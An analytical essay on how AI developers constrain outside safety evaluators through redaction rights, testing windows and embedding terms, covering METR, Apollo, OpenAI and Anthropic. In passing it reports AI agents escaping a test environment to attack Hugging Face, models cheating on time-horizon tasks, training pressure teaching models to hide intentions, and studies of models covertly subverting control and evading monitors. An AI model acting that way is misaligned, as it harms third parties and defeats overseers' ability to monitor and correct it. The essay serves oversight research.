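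The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists the key elements of an effective outside assessment. The list includes confidentiality agreements and sharing only the minimum information necessary, but it doesn't include a right for the assessor to publish.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*, reported that OpenAI's principles of September 2026 give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. A right to request redactions is much weaker than a right to approve the report if the evaluator can refuse the request. Allowing time for fixes is also reasonable if someone sets a deadline, since a developer could otherwise delay the report by putting off the repair.

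### What developers say about publication

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked AI developers about their publication terms for evaluators in a 2025 survey. The answer options ranged from letting evaluators publish their findings independently without approval to keeping all findings internal, and a company could choose several if its evaluators had different terms.

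OpenAI's answers agree with its contract excerpts. Evaluators may publish independent tests of a released model without approval, but they need approval to publish anything from the period before release. OpenAI publishes agreed excerpts from evaluators' reports or writes its own summaries. It shows evaluators the summaries before release but has the final say over what goes into its system cards.

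The Chinese developer Zhipu AI chose four options, including one that committed it to reproducing an independent report in full and another that allowed it to publish a report after review and possible redaction. Both can be true only if different evaluators worked under different terms. Zhipu also wrote that it intended to share its model with organisations it preferred not to name, so its answers may describe plans rather than completed tests. Elon Musk's xAI had commissioned no outside testing before release and skipped the question.

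The survey continued in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, which assessed eight companies and included six questions about outside testing before release. Five companies took part, according to Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025). For the institute's next *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, five of nine companies completed the survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

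Companies with restrictive terms may be the least willing to describe them, so the answers probably make the industry look more open than it is. A company that answers can also describe its usual practice and leave out powers it seldom uses. Contracts would be more informative because they would include those powers.

### METR's reviews of GPT-5 and of Anthropic's risk report

METR has published work under confidentiality terms with OpenAI and Anthropic, but readers learned much more about the omissions in one case than in the other.

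In 2025 METR tested GPT-5 before its release and wrote a report, which OpenAI reviewed. Sato, a METR employee, later listed the redactions in a comment on the web forum LessWrong. METR had removed some details about an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone.

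Redactions can leave a conclusion unchanged but make it harder to check. METR asked OpenAI to confirm a checklist of assumptions because outsiders can't easily test them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Because of redactions, readers could not see all the details when judging how much confidence those answers deserved.

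METR said in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's legal and communications teams both had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that they would check for confidential information and intellectual property, and it says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It is a little odd for a communications team to be involved if the review was only about confidentiality, though the team may simply have been coordinating announcements.

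The same report shows how much such a right could matter. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither figure. It relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors. If those scores were private, OpenAI could have blocked that conclusion, and METR could have published only the measurements it didn't trust.

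Anthropic's arrangement worked differently because Anthropic wrote the main report. It argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions of their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It then asked METR to criticise both the argument and its planned redactions. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR assessed the redactions by four criteria:

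- *Scope*: what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much.
- *Justification*: whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons.
- *Balance*: whether the redactions weighed the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in openness.
- *Materiality*: whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred in the text. METR had seen the full version and confirmed the markings, so readers could be fairly sure that nothing else had been removed. The redactions covered topics such as how Anthropic trained its models and filtered their training data. METR thought they were justified, but it asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted evidence about how much its models had changed from one generation to the next. Anthropic added a summary, and METR told readers that the redactions of this evidence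 were the only ones that mattered to its assessment.

Anthropic still had some power over METR's text because it reviewed the text before publication under a mutual non-disclosure agreement. METR again had an informal understanding that the review was only for confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. METR published its checklist questions but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers. The formal protection for METR's conclusions may have been no stronger than with OpenAI, but readers knew far more about what was missing and whether it mattered.

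Private access also improved the evidence. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An evaluator with only public documents could not have prompted that correction so easily.

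But the process also left readers with a milder review than METR first wrote. The earlier draft listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Much of the drop came from Anthropic fixing problems, which is what a good review should achieve. METR gave both counts in a footnote but did not describe the dropped issues in the published review. It disclosed more in two later reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In March, METR (2026) published both versions of its review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report, with an appendix explaining the differences, and in May METR (2026) did the same for a report on automated research.

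METR has also shown that developers will sometimes give access without a right to approve the report. None of the four companies that took part in its 2026 risk report could veto publication. METR sent them a draft a week beforehand as notice and made only minor edits in response. The companies could still redact their own private information, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. This was less transparent than marking every redaction, but it limited the companies' control to particular facts rather than the whole report. OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol report in June shows that arrangements requiring developer approval also continued.

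### Summaries in system cards

Many readers never open an evaluator's own report. They see only the developer's account of it in the system card, which is released with the model and gets most of the attention. The developer can mislead them by choosing which results to include, without misquoting anyone. Suppose an evaluator runs ten tests and gets six reassuring results and four worrying ones. If the system card describes five of the reassuring results and one of the worrying ones, readers will think that about 17% of the results were worrying, when 40% were.

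OpenAI shows evaluators its summaries in advance so they can object, but it decides whether to change them. A full report protects better against a misleading summary because readers can compare the two. However, evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish a full report of pre-release results. A developer that controls both the summary and the report could publish a flattering summary and withhold the report that contradicts it.

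Nobody has shown that OpenAI has done this, and a developer's account can be better than the evaluator's. When a reader of METR's GPT-5 report asked which version of the model METR had tested, Sato conceded that OpenAI's system card was clearer on that point than METR's report. OpenAI also disclosed, when it released gpt-oss, which of the assessors' recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This let readers judge the rejected criticisms for themselves, which they could not have done from a summary of the conclusions alone.

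### Short testing windows

A developer can also control timing by giving evaluators little time before launch. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access it gave an outside evaluator to its o3 model was more than two weeks and at most three. Zhipu reported more than three weeks. Both answers give the longest period, so other evaluators may have had less time.

Suppose an evaluator gets access 16 days before a launch and needs ten days to run its tests, five to check surprising results and five to write a report. It will finish four days after the launch. If the developer then takes a week to approve the text, the report will appear 11 days after the launch, when journalists have moved on to other stories. The developer's own summary will have been the only account available on launch day, even though the developer did not delay anything improperly.

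Short testing windows can bias results as well as delay them, because models often show more capability when given more attempts. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) cites tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute let models attack simulated computer networks. Raising the limit on how much text a model could process and produce from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. An evaluator that runs out of time will therefore tend to make a dangerous model look safer than it is. A cap on queries can have the same effect, and OpenAI's evaluators were still subject to limits, though higher ones than ordinary customers had.

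Developers have a fair reason to give evaluators access late, because a model two weeks before launch is much closer to the public version than it is two months before. OpenAI partly addresses this by providing early snapshots as well as the final candidates, so evaluators can prepare their tests on the snapshots and repeat the most important ones on the final candidates. Longer reviews are also possible. METR worked with Anthropic on the 2025 sabotage report for 69 days, from 20 August to 28 October, though the models were already public and METR was reviewing an argument rather than working to a launch deadline. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports that OpenAI's newer assessments may last weeks or months.

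### How seldom reports state their terms

Readers could allow for these conditions if evaluation reports described them. Few did when Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, examined 20 reports on advanced AI systems published between 2023 and 2025. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it covered nine kinds of information. The average over all nine was 0.86, but the two most relevant to independence scored lowest:

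| Kind of information | Average score out of 2 | Reports that gave any |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer chose the evaluators, conflicts of interest, pay and contracts | 0.15 | 3 of 20 |
| Access to the model, computing power and time | 0.35 | 7 of 20 |

Even the three reports, all from developers, mostly described contracts with people who had provided human scores for comparison, and said little about the evaluators. The sample's seven reports by METR, Apollo and government institutes scored zero on this measure, although such organisations have the most to gain from showing their independence.

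The sample was small, and the researchers did not select it at random. A three-point scale also can't distinguish a vague sentence about access from a fairly useful paragraph. The scores measure only what reports disclosed, so a report with a score of zero may describe excellent work under generous terms. The count ends in February 2025, before METR's reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which include a note on independence. METR's website now also labels each of its evaluations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks those of GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 as partnerships and those of two DeepSeek models as having no company involvement. These labels show whether a developer took part but don't describe the contract.

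Evaluators told Staufer and colleagues that the gaps arose because they were short of time or thought technical detail was enough to show the quality of their work. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies that the researchers examined, only eight called for reports to cover the integrity of the process, and only two called for them to cover access and resources. OpenAI's 2026 playbook recommends that reports describe the claim under test, the tasks, the system, the budget, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities and the checks for misleading results. It does not recommend disclosing who approved the text or who paid for it.

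Staufer and colleagues propose that every evaluation report include an "audit card", a checklist that would cover the missing information. An evaluator under OpenAI's 2025 terms could not complete the card freely. Because those terms are confidential, the evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to disclose that OpenAI had to approve the report's publication.

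## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. He presented this as a first step towards slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up. The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months, reading its records and talking to its staff, whereas most earlier evaluators tested a nearly finished model from outside.

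### What embedding adds

Tests of a finished model can miss dangers that arise earlier. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that no test of a final version could have caught this, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Before its release, a badly behaved model used inside the company could also tamper with the training of its successor. Outsiders who see only the model can't tell whether the company's monitors cover everything the model does, or how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator and stood to gain from this argument, but the Hugging Face attack is good evidence for it.

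METR reported in March that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In October it reported that a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had done the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered several new vulnerabilities.

An evaluator with access to both records and staff can check one against the other. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave it data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with employees. The system card for Haiku 5.5, a public model, had put the pace of improvement at 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR's comparable figure was 1.9 because it could include the unreleased models. In informal polls,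 Anthropic's employees guessed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated those guesses as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

### What embedding risks

The more an evaluator learns about a company's secrets, the more it has to keep confidential. The company will want some control over a report by anyone who has read its training records, which is reasonable because some of that material would help competitors. The risk of exposing such material to a competitor is greater if one evaluator works inside two competing companies, as METR has agreed to do at Anthropic and OpenAI. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached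 nothing sensitive, but companies can reasonably ask about its security before giving it access.

Working side by side with company staff may also affect the evaluators' judgement. Evaluators who share an office with a company's safety team will get to know its difficulties and may come to share its assumptions. If Moore and colleagues are right about how bias develops, the evaluators won't notice this happening. They may also suggest a fix and later have to judge whether it worked.

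The host company provides outside evaluators with desks, laptops and permission to work on site. According to the news site UA.News, Anthropic compared its arrangement to the inspectors regulators station permanently in the largest banks. But those inspectors have legal authority, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes a report. Anthropic invited its evaluators and can withdraw the invitation, which is the power Gyges objected to.

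### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, outsiders would see the material and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. If METR still has around 35 staff, that is about a sixth of them. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions on narrowly defined grounds. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't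 reveal what Anthropic removed. In earlier reviews of Anthropic's work, METR relied on an informal understanding to protect its conclusions.

It is unclear how narrow the grounds for redaction are. Reuters lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as material that METR can't see, but UA.News describes the same three as examples of what Anthropic can remove from a report. If METR never sees this material, it can't publish it, so the power to redact would matter mainly for other information. That could include details of training and computing power. Anthropic gives these as examples of commercially sensitive information, and METR may need them as evidence.

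No other evaluator has these terms yet. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the bottom tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the bottom tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

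It makes sense to try out a new evaluator on a small task before trusting it with secrets, but the tiers also give Anthropic leverage. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. SecureBio therefore has to criticise a chapter of Anthropic's report while Anthropic decides whether to promote SecureBio to a higher tier. Anthropic could reduce the pressure by publishing the conditions for promotion in advance, or by letting somebody else decide whether SecureBio has met them.

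The terms could have been more restrictive for evaluators. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One of its sources said Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

### Six days at OpenAI

Before the September pledges, OpenAI let outsiders in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI at first allowed two days and later invited them back twice. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* describes the work as unpaid, which fits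 METR's rule against taking compensation for risk assessments.

OpenAI had the right to redact the report. The investigators stated at the front that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This statement is useful, but readers have to trust the investigators' judgment of what was important. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, so readers could compare the two from the start.

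The main weakness was a shortage of time. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to noze. Three people each reading one message a minute for eight hours a day would have needed 49 days to read them all. The investigators gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that the output of these analysis agents was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A longer visit would have left more time to check their work, though the investigators would still have needed their help.

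OpenAI also gained leverage by inviting the investigators back one visit at a time, though there is no sign that the investigators softened anything. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for the restrictive terms, and wanted companies to give a neutral party the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash.

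### Three dismissals

The inquiry also depended on OpenAI's own staff. Soon afterwards, around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, the main technical contact with METR, and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also been involved in investigating the attack. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups about the dismissals.

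Korbak and Balesni both say OpenAI tied their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni, quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), wrote that OpenAI had said it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers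 in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang did not describe a similar conversation, but warned colleagues that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. They added that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe it because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the earlier reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes the *Wall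 Street Journal*'s sources as saying that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may properly dismiss someone for giving away its secrets, even to a nonprofit with good intentions, but OpenAI has not shown that any of the three did so. It may have good reasons not to describe the case in public. Both accounts could be partly true if Korbak shared something he thought METR needed but his managers thought he had no authority to share.

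Whatever led to the dismissals, they may affect evaluations because evaluators need employees to talk to them. An OpenAI engineer considering mentioning a problem to an outsider now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute partly about such contact. The engineer doesn't know exactly what they did wrong, so the safest course is to say very little. OpenAI's power over its staff therefore gives it leverage over evaluators too, even if the evaluators' own contracts protect them completely. Written rules about what employees may share would help, as would the private interviews METR has proposed.

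Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI said at the time that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and less than six weeks later it signed with four organisations, including METR.

### The agreements of November 2026

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The assessors may publish after OpenAI has redacted confidential information, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Apollo's own statement, quoted by thezvi,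 give further details of Apollo's terms. In the table, "not reported" means that none of NPR, Mother Jones and UA.News mentions the term.

| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitors, agreed only provisionally | What is missing from OpenAI's own alignment tests | The internal workings of models during training |
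| Staff who may be interviewed | People OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest others | Not reported | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Not reported |
| Grounds for redaction | Confidentiality, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Confidentiality | Confidentiality | Confidentiality |
| Attestation | Needed to publish what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
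| Payment | Not reported | None, if METR keeps to its usual rule | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cooling-off period | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Disputes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Limit on publication delay | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, so it may well be paying some of these evaluators. Readers also need to know how the contracts handle delay and disputes, if they do, because those unreported terms could matter as much as the reported ones.

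Goodfire is the clearest case for a cooling-off period. It works on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. According to thezvi, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal suggests that its owners value its independence, but they might accept a later offer. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to make improvements. This may make the models safer, but, as thezvi remarks, it resembles consulting more than evaluation.

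METR has more freedom to choose its questions. It will search one reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained by rewarding some actions and not others, for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within the run, but OpenAI selected the run, and the two must agree on access and resources. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that this assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

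### Whether the access is like an employee's

Korbak called Altman's September phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He thought embedding could work only if evaluators had the same access as employees and were not "hired to do a specific job". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors had very narrow access and that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also said that employees help outsiders find their own blind spots, which is difficult if the outsiders can meet only people OpenAI has picked. Under its terms, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on the approved list.

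OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. She said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and can request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, wrote that OpenAI was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

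The critics are right in their main charge, that the access is not like an employee's, though these are reasonable replies to the charge that it is useless. Companies have good reasons to keep outsiders out of some conversations, since their messages include legal advice and personal matters. A list of approved contacts can also keep an evaluator from wasting time. But a rule that the company must join evaluators' conversations with employees discourages the employees who don't want the company to know they have something to say.

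OpenAI looks worse than Anthropic overall, though not in every respect. Anthropic gives METR wide access to internal systems and has encouraged its employees to speak to METR's team as they would to colleagues, but it gives no other organisation this access. Apollo's publication rights at OpenAI also appear better than those of SecureBio, which can't publish at all without Anthropic's approval.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as a credible, voluntary start but insisted that they did not meet Altman's commitment. He may be giving OpenAI a little too much credit. It had promised independent assessments in the White House accord it signed in September, and ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued it in the week of the announcement over 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. OpenAI needed to show it was doing something, which may explain why it acted before anyone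 had settled what embedding should involve.

### Apollo's terms for evidence and attestation

Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Their assessment follows a design that Apollo Research, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), had proposed in September, in which an evaluator tries to confirm or refute specific claims about safety. Apollo will examine four:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
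- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

A precise claim is easier to refute than a general assurance that a model is safe. But OpenAI limits the work to agreed models and periods, so a finding that models attempted nothing would apply only to those models and periods. The records OpenAI has promised for the first stage include behaviour its monitors flagged. If Apollo relied mainly on this flagged behaviour, it could miss whatever the monitors missed.

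OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if providing it is technically impossible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. After Apollo has written its report, OpenAI may also have confidential evidence redacted, including evidence behind the conclusions. It has agreed not to do either merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. These terms are much better than the approval clause in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts.

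The word "merely" is the weak point. Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential, so OpenAI will usually have a legitimate reason to remove an unfavourable fact. Suppose Apollo finds a table showing that monitors missed 30 of 100 planted sabotage attempts. The table might help an attacker evade the monitors, and it might also embarrass OpenAI. If OpenAI removed the table, no outsider could tell which was the reason. One test would be whether OpenAI also redacts equally detailed tables that make its monitors look good. Apollo could report this without revealing the tables' contents.

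What employees say falls under a different rule. Apollo can't publish information based on its discussions with them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. The rule could lead to three results:

| What happens next | What Apollo can publish |
|---|---|
| The logs show a two-week gap | The finding, unless OpenAI redacts it as confidential |
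| The logs are missing, but OpenAI attests to the gap | The finding, with OpenAI's confirmation |
| The logs are missing and OpenAI declines to attest | That OpenAI declined an attestation, and how this limits the conclusions |

The rule is sensible because employees can be mistaken, and a formal statement commits the company to a version of events. It also protects OpenAI from a report based on gossip. But Apollo's summary applies the ban on hiding unfavourable findings to redactions and does not mention attestations. OpenAI could attest to every reassuring remark and refuse to attest to the others. The main protection against this is Apollo's right to disclose a refusal, which would work better if Apollo also reported how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI granted.

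### What readers can infer from a conclusion without its evidence

A reader who sees an evaluator's conclusion but not the evidence has to rely on the evaluator's judgement. How much they should believe the conclusion depends on what it is as well as on how much they trust the evaluator. Suppose a reader gives a company's safety claim a 50% chance of being true and doesn't know whether a careful or a lenient evaluator wrote the report. A careful evaluator reaches the right answer nine times in ten, while a lenient one endorses every claim.

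| Reader's confidence that the evaluator is careful | Chance that the claim is true if the evaluator endorses it | Chance that the claim is false if the evaluator rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 77% | 90% |
| 50% | 63% | 90% |

In the second row, evaluators would endorse 92 of every 100 true claims and 28 of every 100 false ones, so 92 of 120 endorsements (77%) would be correct. Doubts about leniency make a reassuring conclusion less credible but don't affect a critical one, because a lenient evaluator would not have written it. Readers therefore need the evidence most when the conclusion is reassuring. With it, they could judge the claim for themselves and learn whether the evaluator had been careful.

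This reasoning doesn't hold if an evaluator can gain from raising an alarm. Apollo sells tools for monitoring AI agents, so a suspicious reader might also want to see its evidence for bad news. Apollo's explanation of what the redactions change is useful, but the reader is trying to assess Apollo's own judgement. A second evaluator who can see the same evidence and has no stake in Apollo's reputation could offer a better check.

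Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's November report on the company and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that figure.

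Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the danger worse. This argument is serious because publishing some kinds of evidence about a risk can increase the risk, but it also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest.

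The redactions weakened METR's forecast more than its estimate of the recent speed-up. Readers can compare the estimate with the 1.7 in Anthropic's own system card and can see from the estimate's wide range how uncertain METR was. In its forecast, METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles. METR said that its understanding of these obstacles had changed several times during the study and that it was not confident in its forecast, which therefore deserves less weight than the estimate.

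It is also hard to say which direction any bias in the report would take. The finding that Anthropic's research was accelerating was awkward for the company, because its chief executive had just called for a slowdown. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and the finding would please some investors.

McCandlish said this study began well before the embedding programme and was separate from it, so the study doesn't show how Anthropic will use the narrower right to redact that it announced in October. METR's first report as an embedded evaluator will be a better test, particularly if its conclusions depend on the kind of training information that Anthropic removed in November.

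## Rules and funding schemes for AI evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own embedded evaluators and can choose different ones next time. A rule or a funding scheme could take away that choice or make it harder to abuse. How much a scheme would change depends on who appoints the evaluator, who pays it, who decides on publication, and what happens to a developer that refuses access or retaliates. Without any scheme, the developer usually appoints the evaluator, often pays it, sometimes has to approve the report before publication, and faces no penalty for denying the evaluator access.

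### Standards that evaluators write for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for an outside assessment. According to Adan and colleagues, evaluators must be able to put their own questions to the model and, ideally, examine its internals. They also need enough time, enough computing power to explore unexpected results, and control over the scope, the methods and how the findings are presented. Kalkar and colleagues report that Stosz and co-authors, who wrote the standard, also advise evaluators to exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer or has a close relative who does.

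SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's risk report, helped to write AEF-1 and has published an account of how it applies the standard. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and it discloses in every public report which arrangement applied. No payment may depend on the results. Developers see the report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also keeps some of its test tasks secret. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the secret ones, the developer may have trained on the shared tasks, a suspicion also raised by OpenAI's access to FrontierMath.

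AEF-1 handles publication well, but it still lets the developer choose the evaluator and has no penalty for developers that ignore it. Only evaluators adopt the standard, so it is enforced only when they turn down work on worse terms. A small organisation may not be able to afford to do that, and the developer can hire an evaluator that has not adopted the standard.

SecureBio has accepted work on worse terms, since it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its current review. Its principles apply to "every model assessment", which may not include a review of a chapter. If they do cover this review, Anthropic's right of approval is hard to reconcile with the principle that developers can't suppress bad results. The standard would have more force if nearly all credible evaluators jointly refused such terms, as leading medical journals did with sponsors' vetoes.

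### Proposals for audits and embedded assessments

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels for grading outside audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The first level corresponds to the best current practice. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet do audits at the third or fourth level. Publishing an audit's level would show readers how much the auditor took on trust, which most evaluation reports leave out.

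The company would still choose its auditor under this plan, although standard terms of engagement would make it harder to shop for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want other ways of paying auditors "urgently explored". Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, could withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation, but this would not penalise developers that obstruct audits.

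Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain if audits become common. But the new regulator would also oversee their employers, which makes the proposal to create it more credible.

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators have a permanent presence inside the developer and that detailed public reports appear at least every three months. Evaluators would have the same access as senior staff who do similar work, and a developer that refused a request would have to explain why. The developer could redact sensitive information on narrow grounds, but the evaluator would control the text.

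Charnock and colleagues point out that if developers decide when to hold a review, they may choose a time when they expect good findings. Having evaluators permanently present at the developer solves this problem, but it also gives them more time to make friends with the staff. The paper suggests that colleagues based elsewhere should periodically review these evaluators' findings.

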